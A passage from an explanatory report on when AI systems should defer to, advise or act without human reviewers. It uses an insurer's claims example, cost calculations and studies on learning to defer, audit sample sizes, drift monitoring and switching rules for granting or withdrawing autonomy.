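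Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all mistakes cost the same and the person's time is free. The system should defer if the person is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. Adding the cost of time is straightforward. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is wrong about a claim and *q* the probability that a handler deciding alone would be wrong, and suppose that the handler's time costs 8 euros. The insurer should defer when

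200*p* > 8 + 200*q*,

which means that *p* must exceed *q* by more than 4 percentage points. A leak from underfloor heating with *p* at 15 percent and *q* at 14 percent should stay with the AI. A burst-hose claim with *p* at 6 percent and *q* at 1 percent should go to the handler, even though the AI is much surer of it. No single confidence threshold could produce both decisions.

Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants and hospital patients. They replaced the person with a second model that had one extra piece of information, such as the patient's main condition. In one test they reversed 30 percent of this model's answers for one group, either young defendants or male patients. This made the simulated person less accurate overall than the AI, yet the best combination of the two beat both. The AI had learned to defer more often on the group where the simulated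 person was still reliable, though real people's errors are rarely confined so neatly to one group.

Mozannar and Sontag also recommend training the AI and the deferral rule together, so that the AI concentrates on cases where the person is weak. With only 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a jointly trained system and a simulated expert reached 70 percent accuracy, compared with 62 percent for a system that estimated the AI's and the expert's confidence separately.

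A more realistic test simulated an average person using labels that real people had given the same photographs. The simulated person alone was right 95.2 percent of the time. Joint accuracy was 95.1 percent when the system compared separate confidence estimates and 96.3 percent with Mozannar and Sontag's method. But their method passed about half the images to the person, while comparing confidence estimates passed a fifth, so the extra 1.2 percentage points took more than twice as much human work. Whether the gain is worth it depends on the price of that work, which the test didn't include.

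Deferral can also make the overall result less fair. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much higher the false alarm rate was for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for a classifier alone, 0.03 for a simulated reviewer alone, and 0.45 when each tweet went to whichever of the two was more confident. An insurer would therefore have to check the final decisions for bias, since separate checks of the system and its handlers could miss it.

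### What each mode costs

In learning to defer, the person usually decides without seeing the AI's proposal. In recommendation and shared decision, the person does see it. The insurer therefore needs more than the handler's accuracy to work out the cost. It also needs to know how many of the AI's errors he catches and how many correct proposals he wrongly changes.

Suppose again that a wrong decision costs 200 euros. In autonomous execution, the expected cost of a claim is 200*p*.

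In recommendation mode, the handler's review costs 8 euros. He catches 60 percent of the AI's errors, so 40 percent get through, at an expected cost of 0.4 × 200*p* = 80*p* euros. He also introduces a new error in 1 percent of claims, which adds an average of 2 euros per claim. The total expected cost is 10 + 80*p* euros.

In a shared decision, the longer exchange costs 20 euros and catches 90 percent of the AI's errors. The remaining errors cost 20*p* euros and new errors again cost 2 euros, so the total is 22 + 20*p* euros.

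Autonomous execution is cheapest when 200*p* is less than 10 + 80*p*, which means *p* is below 8.3 percent. Recommendation is cheapest from there to 20 percent, and shared decision is cheapest above that.

Now suppose the handlers are busy or bored and catch only 14 percent of the AI's errors. Recommendation then costs 10 + 172*p*. It is cheaper than a shared decision only when *p* is below 7.9 percent, and cheaper than autonomous execution only when *p* is above 35.7 percent. It is therefore never the cheapest mode, and the insurer should switch directly from autonomous execution to shared decision when *p* reaches 12.2 percent.

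| Probability that the AI is wrong | Autonomous execution | Recommendation, 60% caught | Recommendation, 14% caught | Shared decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €4.00 | €11.60 | €13.44 | €22.40 |
| 5% | €10.00 | €14.00 | €18.60 | €23.00 |
| 10% | €20.00 | €18.00 | €27.20 | €24.00 |
| 15% | €30.00 | €22.00 | €35.80 | €25.00 |
| 25% | €50.00 | €30.00 | €53.00 | €27.00 |

The choice of mode therefore depends on how many errors reviewers actually catch, and an organisation that guesses this rate can do worse than one with no reviewers. An insurer that believes its handlers catch 60 percent of errors would choose recommendation at *p* = 15 percent and expect to pay 22 euros per claim. If they catch only 14 percent, it pays 35.80 euros, more than if the AI decided alone. With these prices, recommendation is the cheapest mode for some claims only if handlers catch more than about 41 percent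 of errors. The insurer can measure the rate by slipping claims with known mistakes into the handlers' work.

Higher stakes can also rule out recommendation. If a mistake costs 2,000 euros and everything else stays as in the first example, autonomous execution costs 2,000*p*, recommendation 28 + 800*p* and shared decision 40 + 200*p*. The insurer should now switch directly from autonomous execution to shared decision when *p* reaches 2.2 percent. Its handlers still catch 60 percent of errors in a quick check, but the errors they miss are now too expensive. This is somewhat awkward, since most organisations would probably try a quick human check first when the stakes are high.

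These calculations assume that money can measure every mistake and that the insurer knows *p*. The first assumption fails for serious and irreversible harm, which should override the calculation. The second depends on whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

### Queues, several experts and few labels

The figure of 8 euros for a review also depends on a handler being free. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue. In its model, the system compares the expected cost of an AI error with the cost of deferral, which includes the expert's time and the extra delay for later cases. As the queue grows, the system requires less confidence to answer without review.

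Suppose that after a storm the insurer's queue is six days long and each day of waiting costs 2 euros for rented drying equipment. Recommendation now costs 22 + 80*p* and shared decision costs 34 + 20*p*. Autonomous execution stays cheapest until *p* reaches 18.3 percent, up from 8.3 percent. The true boundary would be higher still, because each claim in the queue also delays the ones behind it. But *p* may also be higher for storm claims, and harder to estimate.

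Saketos and colleagues also address the risk that a few lucky results can lead a system to stop deferring a type of case too soon. The system finds out whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it, so once it stops deferring, it gets no more evidence that could correct the mistake. Their method avoids this by using the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the results so far. With few results that figure is very low, so the system defers often at first and less as evidence comes in.

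They tested the method on mathematics and medical exam questions with small Qwen language models, using the agreement among 20 answers from the same model as a measure of confidence. On the medical questions, agreement predicted accuracy poorly, and a system that used it without correction incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their method. On the mathematics questions, agreement was more informative, and using it without correction worked about as well as their basic method. Their method assumes that experts are always right, which removes the problem that learning to defer set out to solve, so an insurer that used it would teach its system to copy the handlers' mistakes.

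Other recent work relaxes the assumption of one person whose abilities never change. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most research still studies one model and one person, and learns the deferral rule from past data before the system starts work. Its method instead learns what each person or model is good at while the system is running, and limits how much work each receives over the long run. Dang and Montreuil (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, allow for clinicians who are available only during their shifts and whose accuracy may fall as they tire. Their system receives feedback only on whether the expert it chose was right, not on how the others would have done.

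Learning each person's strengths normally takes many examples of their decisions. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of questions that developers must put to experts during training. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) uses as few as 20 labelled examples per expert on CIFAR-10. A model infers each expert's pattern of mistakes from these examples and predicts which of thousands of other images the expert would get right. The deferral rule is then trained on these predictions. With more real examples, its performance quickly approaches that of a rule trained on complete data. But the ten experts were artificial, and each was perfect on eight classes of image and always wrong on the other two. Twenty examples are enough to spot a pattern that stark, but they would be much less useful for detecting that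 a handler is slightly worse than her colleagues at pricing parquet.

### Trying the modes in order

A system does not have to choose the final mode at the start. It can begin with the cheapest one and move to another if that fails. Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024), in *A²C*, built a framework of this kind for security teams that investigate suspected cyberattacks. It has three stages:

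1. **Automate.** A program called the rejector checks whether an alert resembles the types of attack that the AI learned in training. If its score is above a threshold, a classifier identifies the attack without human involvement.
2. **Defer.** If the score is too low, the alert goes to a human expert, along with the reason for the deferral, the classifier's best guesses and reports on current threats.
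3. **Explore together.** If the expert still cannot decide, they investigate with an AI collaborator. Each can suggest analyses and respond to the other's findings, until the expert is satisfied.

The first stage is autonomous execution and the third is shared decision. The second is deferral with some features of recommendation, since the expert sees the classifier's guesses. The developers train the rejector to detect novelty using only familiar cases, because they cannot collect examples of attacks that do not exist yet. An ambiguous case of a familiar type would therefore pass straight to the classifier.

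To test the framework, Tariq and colleagues divided each data set into classes that the AI knew, those that only the expert could know, and those that neither knew. On CIFAR-10, for example, the AI learned to recognise aeroplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships. The strongest expert also knew cars, cats and dogs, and neither knew horses or trucks. The other main data set, KDDCup99, contains records of network attacks. The scores are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false identifications.

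| Stages in use | CIFAR-10 | KDDCup99 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 37.38% | 33.43% |
| AI and deferral to the strongest expert | 64.75% | 35.18% |
| The same, with joint exploration that solves half of the remaining cases | 72.99% | 65.71% |
| The same, with joint exploration that solves all of them | 81.24% | 96.24% |

Deferral hardly helped on KDDCup99 because the attacks that only the expert could recognize were rare. They accounted for about 5,000 records, compared with 107,000 for attacks that neither the expert nor the AI could recognize. So an expert adds little if their extra knowledge covers few of the cases that the AI passes on.

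The gains from joint exploration are much weaker evidence. No people took part in the experiment. The expert was simulated by a rule that determined which classes it got right, and Tariq and colleagues set the success rate of exploration themselves, at 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. The scores rise linearly with that rate, so the 96 percent mostly reflects the assumption that exploration always succeeds.

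In a separate test, instances of GPT-4 played the collaborator and three security analysts with different levels of experience. Across 75 runs, the pairs' success rates on unfamiliar attacks ranged from 29 to 86 percent, with half credit for advising caution. Each rate is based on seven attacks, one of each type. The test shows that such a conversation can reach an answer, but a language model playing a novice analyst is a poor substitute for a real one, who may be tired.

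The order of the stages still makes economic sense. Suppose that the insurer gives a difficult claim to a handler for 8 euros and starts a shared decision, for another 20, only if he cannot settle it. If both approaches are equally accurate, this is cheaper than starting with a shared decision as long as he settles more than 40 percent of such claims alone. However, he must recognize which claims he should not settle alone, because any that he settles with misplaced confidence will never reach a shared decision.

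### When a person and an AI do better together

Adding a human handler can make decisions worse, even if the handler works for free. A handler who catches 60 percent of the AI's errors but introduces new ones in 1 percent of claims reduces total errors only if the AI is wrong more than 1.7 percent of the time. If the handler catches only 14 percent and still introduces errors at the same rate, the AI must be wrong more than 7.1 percent of the time. As the AI improves, a handler who once reduced errors can start to add more than they catch.

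This may partly explain why human-AI combinations did badly when the AI was stronger in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Combinations also showed an average loss across all the experiments, concentrated in decision tasks. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so that average describes older systems and is now mainly of historical interest. The link between how well combinations perform and whether the human or the AI is stronger is more likely to last.

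An average over many experiments also hides differences between ways of combining the two. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these ways in four studies of medical diagnosis. The participants were 14 radiologists reading knee scans, 44 medical professionals reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), 16 orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees assessing endoscopy videos.

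In one arrangement, the participants saw the AI's advice from the start, and in another, they recorded their own answer before seeing it. In a third, which Cabitza and colleagues call displacement, the first person never sees the AI's answer. If that person and the AI agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without knowing about the disagreement, and the majority decides.

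| Accuracy | Knee scans | ECGs | X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Advice from the start | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Own answer first, then advice | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

In all four studies, at least one combination beat both the person and the AI. But asking people to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, a common way to reduce overreliance on AI, did worse than the AI alone in three of them. Displacement had the highest accuracy in three, although its lead over the second-best arrangement on X-rays was not significant. It did poorly on ECGs, where a second opinion was unreliable because participants alone were right only 54 percent of the time. However, they were good at judging when to follow the AI, and they reached 82 percent when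 they saw its advice from the start.

The case for displacement is weaker than the table suggests. Cabitza and colleagues simulated it by combining answers that people had given before seeing any advice, rather than testing it with live participants. For X-rays and endoscopy, they did not compare it with giving people advice from the start. Its lead over the AI in endoscopy is also uncertain, because the paper gives the AI's accuracy there as 80, 82 and 84 percent in different places. None of the arrangements was a shared decision, since the AI never revised its answer in response to the person's.

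Cabitza and colleagues also provide formulas for predicting which arrangement will be most accurate. If *H* is the accuracy of a person and *A* that of the AI, displacement should be right with probability

*HA* + (1 − *H*)*AH* + *H*(1 − *A*)*H*.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the AI is right at first and the second person agrees with it. The third covers cases where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them. When people see the AI's advice, the formulas also require a measure of how well those people tell good advice from bad. Together, the formulas correctly identified the best arrangement in all four studies, but Cabitza and colleagues took the inputs from those same studies, so this was not a test on new data.

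The insurer could use displacement for a simple choice between paying and refusing. Suppose that handlers and the AI are each right 90 percent of the time, and that an independent judgement costs 8 euros. The majority would be right on 97.2 percent of claims, and the insurer would need a second handler for 18 percent of them. The expected cost is about 15 euros per claim, compared with 18 for recommendation and 20 for autonomous execution. But handlers who cannot see a proposal may work more slowly. If an independent judgement costs 16 euros, displacement costs about 24.50 euros per claim, more than either alternative.

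The formula also assumes that the two people and the AI make their mistakes independently. For endoscopy it predicted 89 percent, but the simulation gave 85 percent, probably in part because a video that misleads one doctor tends to mislead others. The insurer's handlers may also make the same mistakes as each other if they all learned to recognise old rot on the same training course.

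## How should autonomy grow or shrink as the data change?

The insurer can only estimate *p*, the AI's probability of error, from past results, which go out of date. Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024) hypothesise in *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* that people's relationship with an AI model goes through four stages as the model improves. People first supervise the model, then treat it as a partner. Next comes a "zone of uncertainty", in which it is hard to tell who should do what, and finally mastery. They argue that the model should become autonomous only at mastery, when nobody disputes that it outperforms human experts.

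That is stricter than the earlier cost comparison, which can favour an AI slightly worse than a handler. The four stages also only increase autonomy, but a storm or a new policy wording can make a model worse overnight, so the insurer also needs a rule for withdrawing autonomy.

### How much evidence autonomy needs

Each type of claim needs its own permitted level of autonomy, because a low overall error rate can hide a high rate for one type. Suppose the insurer audits 1,000 claims and finds that the system was wrong on 1 percent of the 900 burst hoses and 25 percent of the 100 leaks from underfloor heating. The overall error rate is 3.4 percent, well below the 8.3 percent at which recommendation became cheaper than autonomous execution in the earlier cost comparison. But at the 25 percent error rate for underfloor heating leaks, a shared decision was the cheapest mode.

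Splitting the claims leaves fewer results for each type, and a low error rate in a small sample may be luck. Permission should therefore depend on an upper bound, the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The insurer can rule out a rate of *p* or more, at 95 percent confidence, once that chance is 5 percent or less:

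(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors | Time at ten audits a week |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 35 | 3.5 weeks |
| 2.2% (the earlier limit when a mistake costs €2,000) | 135 | 13.5 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 30 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Almost six years |

Requiring a perfect record often fails good systems. A system that is wrong on only 2 percent of claims has an even chance of making at least one mistake in 35. If the insurer instead audits 56 claims and allows one error, it can still rule out an error rate of 8.3 percent, and the same system passes 69 percent of the time.

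The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that they are a random sample of the claims the system will face, that the system stays the same, and that the audit finds every error. These assumptions roughly match the parts of data maturity, and each can fail. For example, 35 claims from one burst main in an apartment block are not independent, and as evidence they are closer to one case than to 35. If the results come from handlers who catch only 60 percent of errors, the insurer needs 59 clean reviews, because the rate of errors they catch must be below 5 percent for the real rate to be below 8.3 percent.

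The insurer must also fix the number of cases in advance. Suppose it instead keeps a running count of claims since the last error and grants autonomy as soon as the count reaches 35. At 500 claims a week, a system that is wrong 8.3 percent of the time will get there after 240 claims on average, or about three and a half days. One that is wrong 15 percent of the time will take about 2,000 claims, or four weeks. Because every system passes this test eventually, passing doesn't show that a system is accurate enough. Testing many types of claim also makes it more likely that some will pass by luck. If the error rate is exactly at the limit for each of ten types, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent.

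Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points to confidence sequences as a statistical method that does allow continuous checking. These are bounds that stay valid no matter how often someone checks them or when they decide to stop collecting data. They are wider than the bounds from a fixed test, so the insurer would need more cases to reach the same conclusion.

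### Systems that learn how far they can act alone

An upper bound tells the insurer whether to allow autonomy for a type of claim that it has already defined. Competence-aware systems try to find out for themselves where autonomy works, by learning from a person's reactions. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe one with four levels of autonomy. The person performs the action, approves it beforehand, supervises it with the power to override, or takes no part. It works as follows:

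1. The designers give the system a model of its surroundings and a list of the levels that it may use for each action in each situation. A delivery robot might need approval to cross a road but be free to drive down a corridor.
2. The system plans a route to its goal. For every step it chooses both an action and a level, so as to minimise the total expected cost, including the cost of the person's help.
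3. The person approves, refuses, overrides or does nothing. The system uses these signals to update its estimate of how the person will react next time.
4. If a higher level looks cheaper but is not on the list, the system has to ask the person for permission before trying it. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration.

They define competence as the most efficient level of autonomy for an action, given full knowledge of how the person would react, so it depends on both the person and the machine. A robot that can open a door well still has low competence at it if its supervisor keeps stopping it.

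In a simulation, a robot delivered packages across a campus with road crossings and doors. These are the shares of its actions at each level:

| Delivery | Person acts | Approval first | Supervised | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| 25th | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 100th | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| 150th | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

The robot's autonomy fell before it rose. By the end, after about 275 signals from the simulated person, it was using the most efficient level in nearly every situation it could still meet on its route.

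People often react to things that the system does not track. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that asks a person for permission to open doors and is refused half the time. The answers look random until the robot tracks the door's weight, because the person always approves light doors and refuses heavy ones. The method searches for such features wherever the person's answers seem inconsistent. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, tested it with simulated drivers, one of whom took over in bad weather and another when traffic built up behind. Without the search, the car learned to leave the driving to the person in many situations that it could have handled. After preliminary work with a prototype vehicle, the team concluded that designers cannot list all the relevant features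 in advance.

The same article varied how consistent the simulated person was. The system still found the best levels of autonomy when a fifth of the reactions were unreliable, but it needed roughly twice as many signals. It coped well with a person whose answers were erratic at first but improved with experience. It also changed its routes to avoid the busy town centre, where it would have needed a lot of help.

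No real people took part in these tests. The method takes the person's judgement as its standard, so a handler who approved everything would teach the insurer's system that it was competent at everything. The proof that the system finds the right levels of autonomy also requires the person's reactions to settle into a stable pattern and every situation to keep producing feedback. Feedback can stop because the method works. In a driving simulation, a car learned to pass an obstacle without supervision after fewer than 60 feedback signals and received none after that, so if the road had changed, it could not have learned this from the person.

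### What each mode hides

Under autonomous execution, handlers no longer judge the cases. Under recommendation they judge every case, but the insurer never learns what would have happened had it followed the proposals they rejected.

Lakkaraju and colleagues described this second difficulty in 2017 as the problem of selective labels. Their main example, recounted in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), is bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether that defendant would have returned for trial. A model trained on the released defendants therefore estimates risk only for people like them, but the judge has to decide about every defendant. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the model estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the probability of an outcome given the recorded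 facts and the human decision that made the outcome visible, but the judge needs P(*Y* | *X*), the probability given the recorded facts alone. Child welfare has the same problem, according to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), because agencies see some outcomes only for the families they chose to investigate.

Suppose the insurer's system proposes to pay 1,000 claims. Handlers refuse 100 of them, often because of something a customer said on the phone that nobody wrote down, and pay the other 900. An audit of the payments finds 27 mistakes, so the system appears to be wrong 3 percent of the time. But if it was also wrong about 60 of the refused claims, its real error rate is 8.7 percent, which is too high for autonomous execution. The records don't show how many refusals were correct, so the real rate could be anywhere from 2.7 percent, if the handlers were wrong about every refusal, to 12.7 percent,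 if they were right about every one.

More data of the same kind would not narrow that range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for cases where the decision maker knew things the record omits. To get a single figure, it must assume that among cases with the same recorded facts, the choice of which outcomes to observe was unrelated to the outcomes, and that every kind of case had some chance of being observed. A handler who relies on phone calls violates the first assumption.

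A random audit satisfies both, because chance alone picks the cases. Under recommendation, the insurer can send a random sample of refused claims to an outside assessor. Under autonomous execution, it can give a random sample of settled claims to handlers who don't see the system's decisions.

In shadow running, the AI decides every case, but only the person's decision takes effect. Solozobov describes this as standard practice at large payment processors before a new model replaces an old one. It would also suit a system that has lost its autonomy, since the system could keep building a record while handlers settled the claims. But shadow running compares only the decisions, not their consequences. It also works badly for tasks with many steps. If the AI would have ordered drying equipment and the handler did not, the rest of the file records events that the AI's decision would not have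 produced.

Staged release exposes a limited number of cases to the real consequences. The insurer might let the system settle a random 5 percent of burst-hose claims, then 20 percent, then all of them. The choice has to be random here too, because if handlers pick the claims that look safe, the first stage will go well but show very little about how the second will go. *Soei* (2026) instead proposes stages for coding agents based on what the agent may do. At first the agent needs approval for its edits. Next it hands back finished work, and people review only the unverified or disputed parts. Later it works with other agents under sampled audits. At the top level it can release software by itself, within a set policy, and loses that right automatically if its results get worse.

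### How slowly a small audit notices a change

Suppose the system settles 500 claims a week on its own and the insurer audits a random 2 percent of them, or ten a week. Then plumbers in the region start using a new pipe connector that fails in an unfamiliar way, and the system's error rate jumps from 5 to 15 percent.

The auditors can now expect 1.5 errors a week instead of 0.5, which is hard to notice from a single week. They will still find no errors in one week in five, and they found two or more in about one week in twelve even before the change. The insurer has to pool several weeks, for example by counting errors in blocks of four weeks (40 audits) and raising an alarm at five or more. If the error rate jumps at the start of a block, the chance of an alarm at the end of that block is 74 percent, and the average wait for an alarm is 5.4 weeks. By then the system has settled about 2,700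 claims and made about 270 more mistakes than it would have at the old rate. At 200 euros each, the extra mistakes cost 54,000 euros.

More audits help, but they cost more. The table compares two audit rates. The alarm rules give nearly the same risk of a false alarm at both rates, and the assessor charges 40 euros per claim.

| | 10 audits a week | 50 audits a week |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rule | 5 errors in 4 weeks | 7 errors in 1 week |
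| Chance of a false alarm within a year | 47% | 46% |
| Average time to notice the jump | 5.4 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| Extra mistakes by then | About 270 | About 80 |
| Cost of audits per year | €20,800 | €104,000 |

The larger audit costs 83,000 euros more a year and saves about 39,000 euros each time the error rate jumps like this, so it pays for itself only if there are more than two such jumps a year. It would probably be better to keep the small audit in ordinary times and enlarge it for a few weeks after a storm, a new policy wording or a model update.

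These figures also assume that auditors reach their verdict at once. If a proper investigation takes six weeks, the system settles another 3,000 claims in the meantime. The insurer also has to look only at recent results. If it used the average since launch, and the jump came after a year at 5 percent, that average would take another 26 weeks to pass 8.3 percent, even if the insurer knew the true result of every claim.

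### Detecting a change before the results arrive

Because results come late, many monitoring tools check the incoming cases for distribution shift instead. They compare the recent mix of cases with the mix from a reference period and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. After a storm, for example, the insurer would see more claims for roofs and fewer for washing machines.

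This works only if the change shows in the cases themselves. Solozobov tested three types of monitor on about 590,000 online purchases. When random noise distorted three of the recorded features, the monitors detected the change in every period. In another scenario the features stayed the same, but more and more of the fraudulent purchases received the label "legitimate", until the recorded fraud rate had fallen from 3.6 to 0.2 percent. The readings were identical to those with no change, because the monitors didn't use the labels. They would also miss a new policy wording at the insurer, since the photographs and quotes would look the same even though the right answers had changed.

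The system's own confidence is not a reliable substitute. Solozobov notes that tools that estimate accuracy from it tend to overestimate performance when the relation between cases and correct answers has changed. Monitoring can also have the opposite problem and flag harmless shifts. For example, photographs are darker in winter, so a monitor may report a change every November even though the system handles them well.

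*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true results with many estimated ones. Suppose a second AI model checks 150 unaudited claims and reports errors in 8 percent of them. On ten claims that people audited, it reported one error and the auditors found two. In its simplest form, the method adds the difference between those two error rates to the estimate, giving 8 + (20 − 10) = 18 percent. With ten audits this correction is very rough, but over many weeks the audits keep a poor second model from biasing the result.

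The combined method raised alarms modestly sooner than a method that used only true results. In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200, with one true result and 15 estimated ones at each step. Its average error since the start passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method using only true results at about step 530. In a test on images, the error passed the limit at step 600 and the alarms came at about steps 760 and 800, while a method with no true results never raised one. The delay arises partly from the guarantee that false alarms stay rare however long the monitor runs, and partly from averaging over the whole period since the start, which lets good early results offset recent bad ones.

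The insurer will therefore often learn of a harmful change from a person before a monitor detects it. Someone at the company wrote the new policy wording and knows when it takes effect. The system's permission to act alone should lapse on that date for the affected claims, even if no errors have appeared.

### Why autonomy should fall faster than it rises

Withdrawing autonomy by mistake usually does less harm than leaving it in place by mistake, partly because a mistaken withdrawal is much easier to discover. In recommendation mode, handlers look at all 500 claims a week and soon see that the system is doing well, whereas in autonomous execution auditors look at only ten and would take longer to notice that it is doing badly.

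At the earlier prices, using recommendation needlessly when the true error rate is 5 percent costs the insurer an extra 4 euros a claim, or 8,000 euros over four weeks. Autonomous execution at an error rate of 15 percent costs 8 euros a claim more than recommendation, or about 22,000 euros over the 5.4 weeks before the small audit detects the higher rate. The insurer should accept some false alarms to avoid the larger loss.

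*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) builds this asymmetry into a rule for AI agents that learn how a professional works. The agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. It moves up a level only if it needs fewer corrections than it did three evaluation periods earlier, its correction rate is below a fixed ceiling, and a person authorises the promotion. Where a reliable automatic scorer exists, enough of the agent's work must also score well. The system demotes the skill immediately, without a human decision, if the correction rate rises above a limit or the cases become too unfamiliar. The agent must then meet all the promotion conditions again to return to the higher level.

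The pilot that Weber and Taneja report measured answer quality and did not test the promotion rule. The rule is flawed because a skill that has needed no corrections for four periods cannot improve on zero, and so fails the first condition. Weber and Taneja also point out that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped reading, and they recommend planting occasional errors to check.

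Reducing autonomy quickly is only cautious if people do better than the AI on the changed cases. Handlers may not have time for 500 extra claims, though the insurer can limit this problem by withdrawing autonomy only for the affected type of claim. Handlers may also know no more than the system about the new pipe connector. In that case, switching to recommendation would achieve little, and a shared decision or an outside expert would be better until somebody understands the connector.

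### What a switch costs

Every change of mode takes time and attention, so frequent switching has its own drawbacks. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that takes these into account when learning when to switch. At each moment, it adds up three penalties: one for what happens, one for having that particular person or machine in control, and one if control has just changed hands. It then looks for the switching rule with the lowest expected total.

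Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues tested a method for switching control between a machine and a human in a simulated car on a three-lane road. Hitting a stone carried a 4-point penalty and hitting another car a 10-point penalty. The machine had learned to drive on an empty road. The simulated human judged dangers with some random error but was more reliable than the machine in heavy traffic. Over thousands of short drives, the method learned to use the machine when the road was quiet and the human when it was busy. When switching and human control carried no penalty, it used the human more often in heavy traffic. The method assumes that people drive the same way however often they take over, which the researchers acknowledge is often false in practice.

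Switching costs also mean that the best point for handing control over differs from the best point for taking it back. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) derives both points for a person and a machine with a common goal. Suppose a change of control costs the handler 6 euros' worth of effort and the system 2 euros. A handler in control should pass a claim to the AI only if that saves more than 8 euros. Once the AI is in control, taking the claim back must also be worth the effort, and the handler may not follow through because he is tired or trusts the system too much. If he carries through 75 percent of such interventions, they are worthwhile when the expected saving is at least 6 / 0.75 = 8 euros. When the difference is smaller than that in either direction, whoever has the claim should keep it. If he carries through only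 30 percent, the saving has to reach 20 euros, unless the AI offers to hand over.

In a test that involved holding a small drone at a set height, this rule scored better than permanent human control or permanent automation. Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet measured how often real operators intervene.

### Two thresholds and a minimum stay

The gap between the two points is the hysteresis that Rouse's team found in queueing research in the 1970s. The insurer can apply it to the standing permission for a whole type of claim. Suppose it audits enough to get a usable estimate of the error rate every week. (With ten audits a week, each estimate would be a multiple of 10 percent, so it would have to pool several months.) The table shows the mode that three different rules choose after each estimate:

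- **One threshold:** autonomous execution below 8.3 percent, recommendation above it.
- **Two thresholds:** leave autonomous execution above 8.3 percent and return to it only below 6 percent.
- **Minimum stay:** the same two thresholds, with at least four weeks in recommendation and at least one in autonomous execution.

| Week | Estimate | One threshold | Two thresholds | With minimum stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
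| 1 | 7.5% | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| 2 | 8.8% | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation |
| 3 | 7.9% | Autonomous | Recommendation | Recommendation |
| 4 | 8.7% | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation |
| 5 | 5.6% | Autonomous | Autonomous | Recommendation |
| 6 | 8.6% | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation |
| 7 | 8.0% | Autonomous | Recommendation | Recommendation |
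| 8 | 5.8% | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| 9 | 5.5% | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| 10 | 7.9% | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| **Switches** | | **6** | **4** | **2** |

The second threshold prevents the returns in weeks 3 and 7, when the estimate was just below the limit. The minimum stay prevents the return in week 5, after a single good week.

All of this movement could be noise around a constant error rate of 7.4 percent, the average of the ten estimates. In that case, autonomous execution would have been right throughout, and each week in recommendation would have wasted about 540 euros. Compared with the first rule, the third avoids four switches but keeps the system in recommendation three weeks longer, at a cost of about 1,600 euros. The third rule is better if a switch costs more than about 400 euros, which seems likely when handlers have to drop other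 work and learn the current state of the claims. Waiting costs little here because the two modes cost almost the same near the threshold.

When the error rate is far above the threshold, for example at 15 percent, each extra week of autonomous execution costs 4,000 euros more than a week of recommendation. The minimum time in autonomous execution should therefore be short, and the system should leave that mode immediately after a serious mistake or a known change in the policy.

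## What goes wrong when control is handed over at the wrong moment?

Withdrawing autonomy quickly protects the insurer's customers only if a handler can take over. The handler may have spent the morning on other things and may not know why the system stopped. The claim is half finished, with drying equipment still in the customer's kitchen. Researchers have studied these handovers most closely in control rooms, cockpits and cars, where people may have only seconds to respond.

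### Out of the loop

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people lose awareness and readiness when a machine has been doing their work. The paper deals mostly with industrial process control.

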